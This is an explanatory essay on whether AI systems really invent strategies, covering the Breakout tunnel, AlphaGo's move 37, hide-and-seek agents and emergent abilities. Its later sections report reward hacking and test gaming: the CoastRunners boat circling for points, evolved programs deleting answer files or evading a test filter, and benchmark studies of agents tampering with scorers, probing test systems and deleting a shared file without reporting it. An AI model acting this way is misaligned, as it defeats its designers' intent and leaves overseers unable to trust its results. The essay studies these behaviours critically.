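# Famous stories of AI systems inventing strategies, and what later tests showed

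## The four famous cases and the terms needed to judge them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn what to do from experience or data, and they sometimes do things their builders neither programmed nor expected. A few of these cases became famous in the 2010s and early 2020s as signs that machines can invent strategies. A program playing a video game tunnelled through a wall of bricks. A Go program played a move that professionals took for a mistake. Simulated players of hide-and-seek barricaded themselves in with boxes, and language models seemed to pick up arithmetic suddenly as developers made them larger. Experiments can settle some of the disputes about these cases. Other disputes come from loose wording, because popular accounts don't distinguish between the claims that a system did something, that it was trying to do it, and that it knew why it worked.

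### The cases as the public met them

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick knocked out. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a program that learned this and six other Atari games from the screen image and the score. It averaged 168 points at Breakout against a human expert's 31. The paper does not mention the strategy that became famous, which reached the public in February 2015 with a version that played 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described how the program first dug a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to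 play Atari games*, reported for PBS that the research team had not thought of this. The popular reading is that the program worked out a clever trick its makers did not know.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its move 37 was a black stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said, "It's not a human move," in a Wired report preserved in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching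 Google’s AI play Go* (2016). AlphaGo won the game, and the match by 4–1. Lee said of the move, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGo*). The popular reading is that a machine had an original idea in a game that people had studied for thousands of years.

In September 2019 OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, released videos of small simulated figures playing hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. At first the hiders ran away. Later they pushed boxes together into shelters and locked them in place. The seekers used ramps to climb in, so the hiders started locking the ramps away before the seekers could move. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, who described the experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), expected the contest to end there. But the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them across the floor to the shelter, which the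 researchers called box surfing, and the hiders responded by locking every box they could. The popular interpretation is that the agents taught themselves to use tools with only the game to learn from.

The last case comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of tasks at which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. The paper calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of short sums, for instance, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion adjustable numbers scored well above that. The popular reading is that new skills appear suddenly and without warning once a language model is big enough.

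### Reward, policy and value

The Atari program and the hide-and-seek figures learned by reinforcement learning, and AlphaGo partly did too. An agent (the program that acts) receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward. In Breakout the reward is the change in score. In hide-and-seek the hiders get +1 at each moment when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Neither reward is defined in terms of tunnels, boxes or ramps. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and training changes the policy so that the agent gets more reward. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy or the estimates behind it. The network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers that are tuned during training.

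Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. The usual remedy is to score an action by the whole stream of reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have either 1 point now or 10 points a hundred steps from now. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points are worth about 3.7 points now, so the agent does better to wait. With γ = 0.9, they are worth less than a thousandth of a point, so it does better to take the 1 point. How far-sighted a trained agent looks therefore depends partly on the γ its designers chose.

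The agent cannot see the future stream of rewards, so it learns to predict it, and this prediction is the value estimate. In Mnih and colleagues' method, the network outputs one estimate for each available action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that arrived plus γ times the best estimate at the next step. Over many repetitions, credit spreads back from the moment of scoring to the actions that led to it. The researchers plotted the estimate for Seaquest, a submarine game. It jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The estimate is only a forecast of score and does not include why the points will come, though its rise before any points arrive can look like anticipation.

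An agent that always took the action it rated best would seldom discover a better one. The Atari program therefore began by taking only random actions, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over its first million frames. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, described its progress at Breakout in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016). After 100 games the agent still missed most balls, after 300 it returned nearly all of them, and after another 200 it was tunnelling through the wall.

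### Self-play

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. Each improvement on one side also changes the problem for the other. In hide-and-seek, according to Baker and colleagues, the hiders were building shelters after about 25 million games, and the seekers needed another 75 million to start using ramps. The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only 10 million more. Box surfing appeared after about 380 million games in total. The competition produced this sequence of lessons without anyone writing it, and the researchers call it an "autocurriculum".

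Self-play makes progress hard to measure because a team's reward depends on how good its opponents have become. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they began locking the boxes to stop the seekers from surfing on them, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box.

### Looking ahead with a network as guide

Since the first days of computer chess, game programs have combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position reached is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design, and people wrote its evaluation rules by hand.

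The recipe failed in Go for two reasons, which Hassabis gave in the University of Oxford lecture. First, an average position offers about 20 moves in chess and about 200 in Go, so looking four moves ahead means considering some 160,000 sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Second, nobody knew how to write the evaluation for Go. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same.

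AlphaGo used neural networks for both jobs. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves strong amateurs made in 100,000 games from the internet. This network then played millions of games against itself, until the improved version beat the original 80 per cent of the time. DeepMind had the improved version play 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from each position.

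During a match, the two networks guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before the program chooses a move. The policy network selects a few plausible moves, and the search follows each one through a series of plausible replies. The value network evaluates the positions at the ends of these branches. The program averages the evaluations for each starting move, and the search spends more time on moves with better averages. Plaat describes this kind of search as leaving moves out on purpose, whereas older chess programs tried to examine every move. AlphaGo may play a move because the policy network favoured it from the start, or because the search found strengths in a move that the network had rated low.

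The Atari program does none of this. It reacts to the last four frames on the screen. In the same lecture, Hassabis called it "a kind of stimulus response system" without much long-term planning.

### Language models, their size and their scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training then adjusts the network slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across an enormous collection of writing. The error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was one in four, the error is 1.39; if it was one in two, the error is 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average of this error over a large amount of text, and lower is better. A base model is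 one that has been through pretraining but no further training by reward or instruction.

A model's size is commonly measured by its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, or by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The two usually grow together, but DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its earlier Gopher and took a similar amount of compute. The same ability can also appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues placed the jump in arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3, and at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations for Google's LaMDA.

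To test a language model, researchers often give it a few solved examples followed by a new question and let it continue the text. They then score the output using a rule called a metric. For example, the correct answer to 347 + 568 is 915. Under an exact-match metric, an answer of 914 scores zero, like any other wrong answer. Under a metric that gives credit for each correct digit, it scores two thirds. If a model's answers gradually get closer to the truth, its per-digit score will rise steadily, but its exact-match score won't improve until its answers are completely right.

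### Behaviour, strategy and understanding

"The ball goes through a gap" describes behaviour, and anyone watching the screen can check it. "It aims for the gap" attributes a strategy, meaning that the agent directs its actions at the gap and would change them to match if the gap were elsewhere. "It knows why gaps help" attributes understanding, a grasp of the cause that would let the agent tell when a gap is useful and when it isn't. The same three levels of claim exist in all four cases.

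| Case | Behaviour | Strategy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The ball goes through a gap at the side of the wall | The agent aims for the gap | It knows that a ball behind the wall hits many bricks |
| Move 37 | A stone lands on an open part of the board | AlphaGo plays there for the sake of a later gain | It knows what makes the stone useful, and where the same idea would fail |
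| Hide-and-seek | A box ends up in a doorway | The hiders put it there to keep the seekers out | They know that solid things block the way, and would use another object if they had no box |
| Language models | The score on short sums jumps between two sizes | The larger model follows a procedure for adding | It knows what adding is and when a problem calls for it |

Published accounts varied in how carefully they described what the systems had done. The Guardian's *Google develops computer program capable of learning tasks independently* (2015) credited the Atari agent with "its own strategies for winning", though Hassabis declined in the same article to call the tunnel a "creative step". Baker and colleagues wrote that the hiders "intentionally" modify their surroundings. Wired made the strongest claim, that AlphaGo had shown with move 37 that it understood, or at least seemed to imitate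 understanding. The passage appears in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017).

Watching more of the same behaviour cannot show which description is right. For example, a woman cycles to work at ten past eight every morning. Just before a level crossing, she turns left at a bakery and takes a longer route over a bridge. She may do this out of habit, without ever having thought about it, or to avoid the barrier, or because she knows that the barrier comes down for the 8.12 train and that the detour is worth taking only for that reason. On an ordinary morning, she would turn left in all three cases.

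A controlled test changes only one condition. Suppose she spends a night at a friend's house and reaches the crossing by a different street, one without a bakery. If the turn was a habit tied to the bakery, she will ride straight up to the barrier; if she means to avoid the barrier, she will look for another way round. Now suppose she is back on her usual route, and the railway moves the train to 8.40 and tells her. If she knows why the detour saves time, she will ride straight on the next morning. If she has only learned that turning left gets her to work sooner, she will keep turning left until she happens to find out that the crossing is now open.

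Such tests can mislead. If she never read the railway's message, her left turn the next morning tells us nothing about what she understands. A program can also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a change to the picture on the screen that disrupts how its network processes images, whatever its strategy. A good test therefore also includes, for comparison, a change of the same size that should not matter. This is easy to arrange with a program, at least, because a researcher can return it to exactly the same state and repeat the same situation a thousand times.

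## Three ways to read a surprising behaviour

Most people with a view about the Breakout tunnel or move 37 base it on a general argument about what surprising behaviour shows, not on a controlled test. Three such arguments are common. On the *discovery reading*, the system found a strategy or idea for itself and can in some sense use it as a strategy or idea. On the *sceptical reading*, people who tell the story credit the system with more than its behaviour shows, and a simpler cause explains that behaviour. On the *safety reading*, the lesson is that the designers were surprised. Optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a system towards a higher score, finds results that nobody foresaw, whether or not the system understands what it is doing.

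Hassabis declined to call the Breakout tunnel a creative step, but later described move 37 as a "creative spark".

### The discovery reading

The case for discovery is an argument by elimination. Nobody programmed the Breakout agent to dig a tunnel or showed it a game in which a player dug one, and its reward was the score, which leaves training as the source of the strategy. Baker and colleagues made the same kind of case for hide-and-seek, where the reward had nothing to do with boxes. They had not expected box surfing, so they can hardly have steered the agents towards it on purpose.

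AlphaGo is a harder case, because its first network learned from human games. Hassabis cites the commentators' surprise at move 37 as evidence that the program could "go beyond mimicking human experts". David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, gives a clearer example in its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of an interview in which he describes the program's 40 days of training. It worked out the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people have refined over centuries. Later it replaced some of them with its own sequences, which professionals now study and play.

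The rediscovery is at least as important as the new sequences. Human players already knew the joseki were good, so a program that reached them without being shown them must have had a way of finding good play. That is a reason to take seriously the new sequences that the same training produced next.

Silver also explains how a program could be creative without a flash of insight. Self-play constantly tries variations and keeps the ones that work. Silver calls each of these a "micro discovery", and millions of them can add up to an idea that no human has had. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines a creative invention as one that is original and effective, which fits Silver's explanation. By that definition, natural evolution is creative too, although it has no foresight or intentions.

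There are also examples outside Go. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play repeated games, in which the same two players meet again and again. The agents arrived at a strategy called zero-determinant extortion, which lets one player secure the larger share of what the two gain by cooperating. Game theorists had described it less than ten years earlier, but the agents had no access to their work. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100. Good players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. Noam Brown, one of the program's developers, recalls that the professionals left the match intending to overbet more often, and says the tactic has since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

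Experts taking up a strategy is good evidence that it works and that they were not already using it. It is weaker evidence about whether the program has an idea or only a habit. A professional who adopts overbetting can explain it to a student or work out whether it suits a different kind of poker, but the match did not require Libratus to do either. The elimination argument has a similar gap, because it shows only that training produced the behaviour, and training can produce habits as well as ideas.

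Hassabis thinks that finding a new strategy in Go falls short of true invention, which would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics argue that observers read their own reasons into what they see. Someone who sees a box end up in a doorway knows why they would have put it there, so they say that the hider *barricades* the door. Students of animal behaviour had the same problem. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains it just as well.

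Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the habit form. Tony used to push its head between the railings to look out at the road, and one day it happened to do this under the latch and the gate swung open. The dog fumbled for about three more weeks before it went straight to the right spot. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches. Reinforcement learning agents learn in much the same way, and people who see only the trained agent are in the visitor's position.

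The most famous cautionary case is Clever Hans, a horse that a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and Hans could answer strangers as well as its owner. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then began to change one condition at a time. Hans was nearly always wrong if the questioner did not know the answer, and also failed when blinkers hid the questioner from view. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and straightened up very slightly when the count reached the right number. Hans tapped until the questioner straightened up. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements deliberately, without asking a sum.

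More public demonstrations would never have exposed this, because the questioner usually knew the answer. Nobody had cheated, and von Osten sincerely believed in his horse's abilities.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott accused AI researchers of fooling themselves in a related way. Programmers label the parts of a program to remember what each is for, and McDermott's colleagues liked labels such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood something. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a celebrated program of the 1950s, would have caused less excitement if it had been called the Local-Feature-Guided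 Network Searcher.

The practice continued after the programs he was writing about. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists methods named "curiosity" and "fear" and a family of tasks named "reading comprehension". Such names suggest an everyday meaning that nobody has had to argue for. Researchers who examined the questions in one reading comprehension test found that 73 per cent could be answered from a single sentence. Only 2 per cent required more than one sentence, and the rest were ambiguous or faulty. A high score on that test is a real result, but it shows much less than the name "reading comprehension" suggests.

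Lipton and Steinhardt also object to papers that present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network and often makes training easier. The paper that introduced it attributed the benefit to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the way each layer's inputs drift as the earlier layers change. It did not specify how to measure this drift, and later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. By then another paper had already described the explanation as well known. The technique did work, which probably helped the explanation spread. Steinhardt admits to the same fault in his own papers, one of which attributed a weakness in certain systems to the high dimensionality of their data without testing this by experiment.

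By the same standard, the claim that hiders move boxes *in order to* keep the seekers out is speculation until a controlled test supports it.

Lehman and colleagues describe a close counterpart to Clever Hans in a computer. Three researchers bred small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled the answers every generation, so each network had to learn them during its lifetime. Some networks scored very well, but the researchers found that these had almost no connections and used little of the information about the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, so the networks only had to do the opposite of whatever had last worked. Presenting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

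Both examples are persuasive because somebody found the simpler cause and showed that the behaviour depended on it. Morgan's canon only tells people which explanation to prefer while they lack evidence, and a sceptic who relied on it alone could dismiss any behaviour, including a human's. Morgan himself allowed the higher explanation where there was independent evidence for it. It is also hard to say which explanation of a neural network is the lower one. An agent that had stored a separate reaction to each of a million screens would be doing something cruder than aiming for a gap, but it would have to store far more. So a sceptic who says that an agent is "only" following a cue also needs to identify that cue by experiment.

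### The safety reading

In another reading of Clever Hans, von Osten rewarded right answers to teach arithmetic, and the horse found a way to earn the rewards that he had never considered. For anyone who has to rely on a trained system, the chance that it will do the same may matter more than what it understands.

The standard AI example comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game in late 2016 with Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and published the result as *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers wanted an agent that could race, and they rewarded it with the game's own score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. They had already included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. But the agent found an isolated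 lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it still scored 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

The explanation requires no understanding on the agent's part. Turns that led to another target brought more points, and training made them more likely. A sceptic can accept this, and so can someone who holds the discovery reading, because the lagoon loop was original and, by the score the agent was given, highly effective. In the view of Dharna and colleagues, the same optimisation produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits. The difference between the boat and move 37 is that the score in Go matched what people wanted, since the aim of the game is to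 win, while the boat's score did not.

The loop also looks obvious in hindsight, because targets that keep reappearing can provide reward indefinitely, whereas a race ends. Lehman and colleagues warn about this effect and ask readers not to assume that they would have predicted the outcome. They define surprise as a large difference between the outcome and what the experimenter expected, so whether a behaviour is surprising depends on the experimenter.

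Their paper was the first large collection of such stories, which until then had circulated mostly by word of mouth. It concerns digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Those who had done the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

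Some of the stories are simple cases of a badly chosen score. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or perhaps slither, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which also somersaulted to travel further. In another experiment, candidate programs earned a high score if their output was close to a correct answer stored in a text file. Many of them suddenly got perfect scores, although they plainly did not work. One candidate had deleted the answer files, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all the others.

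Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates levelled off for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He switched to inputs drawn from the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so a fast one could pass the test by chance. He eventually succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the experiment ran.

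Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms were "playing dead", a phrase McDermott would probably have objected to. A plainer description is enough to explain the result. The filter removed every mutant that copied quickly during the test, so the only fast copiers that survived were those that happened to copy slowly while being tested. Ofria's problem is just as serious under this description, because his test no longer measured how the organisms behaved outside it.

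*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to that collection, with two of the same authors, and covers machine learning more widely. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts, though in some cases the compilers also asked the people involved for details. An appendix gives the source of each story. The compilers mostly left out staged tests of whether a system will deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted behaviour that surprised researchers who were trying to do something else.

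In one story, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects. People watched short clips filmed from a single camera angle and picked the one that looked closer to success, and their choices determined the agent's reward. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In another story, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, to encourage it to explore. The agent left the first house and then stayed in the starting town, near animated water and flowers that kept producing slightly new pictures. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

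First-hand testimony is limited evidence. The people who built a system know best what they expected of it, but they also like a good story, and few of these experiments have been repeated by anyone else. Dharna and colleagues set out to verify the history of each case, yet they describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, while OpenAI's post shows a web game running through Universe. They also suggest that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with an altered course.

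### From anecdotes to rates

The larger weakness is that a list of anecdotes doesn't show how often surprises happen. The ninety submissions are the stories people sent in, and people don't write to a mailing list about experiments that went as planned. The collections are compatible with one surprise in every ten experiments or one in every hundred thousand.

The usual reply, that one case is enough to prove something can happen, is sound for claims about possibility. If an engineer says that an agent can only score well at a racing game by racing, the boat is a counterexample, however many other boats finished the course. But both collections also make claims about frequency, which stories chosen for being surprising cannot support. Lehman and colleagues call creative surprise "routine" and suggest that it may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. Dharna and colleagues call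 unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI.

Longer lists do not solve the problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 user reports, which it labels "Reports, not verified events". It classes 6 per cent of them as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. That figure is a share of complaints, and the number of uneventful sessions that went unreported could be in the millions or far lower.

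To measure how often a behaviour occurs, somebody has to choose the tasks in advance and count every run. The security company Gray Swan did this in a test it published on 1 December 2026 as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

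Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal describes these figures as shares of scenarios, but they appear to be shares of runs, because Gray Swan's definition refers to runs and 62.8 per cent of 25 scenarios would be 15.7, which is not a whole number. This range weakens any claim that cheating is simply what optimised systems do. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so even models from the same company differ widely.

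The figures are rough. Agents repeated each variant of a task only five times, and the 4.1 per cent that Faisal gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks, since agents will cheat more in a scenario with an easy shortcut than in one without.

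The reported rate of cheating also depends on how it is counted, so a percentage means little without its denominator. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1 per cent of the passes, or about 15 per cent of all runs without the warning. An earlier audit of a different set of logs, by the American standards agency NIST, had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of them.

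Kouremetis's study also included a controlled test, which changed the instructions but kept the tasks the same, and so revealed effects that an anecdote could not. Under the strictest warning, his measure of the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system itself.

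Cheating also gives sceptics some support. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and notes that it can make a model look more able than it is. Like Clever Hans, a model that finds the answer online passes a hard test without showing the skill the test was for. This is also a result the test's designers did not want.

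But these rates measure how often agents depart from what people intended, not how often they will do so in ways nobody thought to look for. Researchers can count only the kinds of cheating they know how to recognise, and once they have a category for tampering with the scorer, finding it is no longer a surprise.

### Questions that could settle the disagreement

The question "did it really invent a strategy?" can't be tested directly, but it contains narrower questions that an experiment or a good record can answer. One is whether the behaviour depends on the thing the story names, such as the gap in the Breakout wall. Another is whether what the agent learned transfers to a different task or setting. The discovery reading needs good results on both questions. They hardly matter for the safety reading, because OpenAI's boat failed as a racer even if it could circle only in that one lagoon.

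With Move 37, the question is whether the move was both new and good. The spectators' astonishment is weak evidence that it was, since a strong player's blunder also astonishes people. Game records can show whether humans had played the idea before, and stronger programs can evaluate the move.

With language models, the dispute is partly about whether an ability arrived suddenly. This matters greatly to the safety reading because developers cannot prepare for an ability that gives no warning. The sceptic's simpler explanation would be that an all-or-nothing metric made gradual improvement look sudden. The dispute is also about whether the training data already contained examples of the ability. The argument by elimination assumed that nobody had demonstrated the strategy, which was easy to establish for an agent that had seen only Breakout but is very hard for a model trained on a large part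 of the internet.

Finally, all three readings depend on whether the behaviour happened as reported. The safety reading may be the most vulnerable to inaccurate reports, because many of its recent examples are stories about agents that deceive people or resist being switched off. How much such a story shows can depend on how the instructions were worded. If the researchers told the agent to pursue its goal no matter what, they have much less reason to be surprised when it does.

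## Whether the Breakout agent learned to dig tunnels

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues claimed that their program could "master difficult control policies" for Atari games from the raw screen image. Their 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, set a higher standard. It opens by arguing that an agent in a complex world must form efficient representations of what it observes and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". Kumaran and Hassabis, who co-wrote the paper, then wrote in a Google post that the agent had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies", and gave the Breakout tunnel as their example.

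If an agent has learned to aim for tunnels, it should aim for one wherever it is, even in places where the agent has never dug. It may instead have learned only a way of hitting the ball that tends to open a hole in one particular place, in which case it will keep hitting the ball there. From 2017 onwards, several groups altered Breakout to test which of these their agents had learned, though none used the original network.

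### How the network learned

Researchers call the 2015 agent a deep Q-network, or DQN, because Q is the usual symbol for the estimated value of an action. Plaat describes its learning as end-to-end: the network goes straight from pixels to joystick actions, and nobody tells it that the screen contains a ball, a bat or bricks. Q(s, a) is its value estimate for taking action a after observation s. If that action brings a reward r and a new observation s′, training moves the estimate towards this target:

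y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The last term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available next. If the game has ended, the target is r. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Suppose γ is 0.99, the ball has just hit a brick, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 6.0. The target is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94, so training would raise an old estimate of 6.5.

This can easily become unstable because the network is learning from its own forecasts. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) describes the two remedies in DQN. In experience replay, the program stores its past experience and trains on it later. The program also uses a second copy of the network to compute the targets, and updates that copy only at fixed intervals so that the targets don't shift with every training step.

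The program also clips changes in the score before learning from them. Any rise counts as +1, any fall as −1, and no change as 0, so that the same settings work for games that award points on very different scales. In Breakout, bricks near the top of the wall are worth more points than bricks near the bottom, but clipping makes them count the same, so the agent had no reason to get behind the wall for the extra points. Zahavy and his co-authors saw the effect of clipping in Pacman, where their network gave low values to screens that showed an occasional bonus box worth 100 points.

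### Why a tunnel pays

A tunnel makes points come faster, because a ball in front of the wall has to come all the way back to the bat after each brick. Suppose that a ball behind the wall hits a brick every 5 steps and a ball in front of it hits one every 40. These step counts are only illustrative. With a discount factor of 0.99, and counting the first brick at time zero, the two streams of reward are worth:

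Behind the wall: 1 + 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 20.4

In front of the wall: 1 + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁸⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) ≈ 3.0

The sums assume an endless supply of bricks, but this makes little difference because a run of only 60 bricks behind the wall is already worth 19.4.

Suppose the agent is 100 steps from breaking through and hits bricks at steps 0, 40 and 80 on the way. Those three bricks are worth 2.1, and the faster stream that starts at step 100 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 20.4, or about 7.5. The total of 9.6 is more than three times the value of staying in front of the wall. The estimates rise as the hole gets deeper and the breakthrough gets closer, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will favour shots that deepen the hole. With a discount factor of 0.9, the breakthrough would add less than a ten-thousandth of a point, and the agent would have almost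 no reason to dig.

The agent can be far-sighted in this sense without any concept of a tunnel, because the calculation uses only the timing of rewards. The calculation is the same for a tunnel on the left, on the right or in the middle, but the network learns its estimates from the screens that come up in training. If the agent accidentally opened the left side of the wall a few times early in training, the network would learn that screens with a nearly open left side are valuable, and the agent would go on to produce more of them. It might never see a nearly open right side. Whether the network generalises from one side to the other depends on which features of the image it has learned to use, and can't be determined from the reward calculation alone.

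### Signs of a strategy in ordinary play

Zahavy and his co-authors trained their own DQN and recorded 120,000 game states as it played. For each state, they saved the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, which it uses to compute its estimates. They then used a technique called t-SNE to draw a map that places states with similar numbers close together, so states that the network processes in similar ways form clusters. The researchers coloured the map by features such as the ball's position and whether any column of bricks was clear, and worked out by eye what the states in each cluster had in common.

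The Breakout map showed play in two stages. In the first, a group of three clusters, the agent was cutting a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The clusters differed in whether the ball was heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back after hitting bricks. Once the agent entered this group, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Every path then passed through a single point on the map into a second group, in which the agent kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. The value estimate rose as bricks disappeared from the tunnel and peaked when the ball could get through, as expected from how the value is calculated.

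A bug in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, sometimes let the ball pass through the tunnel before the agent had finished cutting it. The network put these states in a separate cluster and valued them as highly as states with a completed tunnel. Zahavy and his co-authors took this as a sign that the network had learned about the game's dynamics as well as the look of the screen.

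This is the best evidence that the agent discovered tunneling, because the network was of the same kind as the original and nobody had told it to divide the game into stages. But all of this evidence comes from ordinary games in which the tunnel was on the left. An agent that habitually sent the ball left would also stay in the first stage until a hole opened there, so ordinary games can't distinguish between the two explanations.

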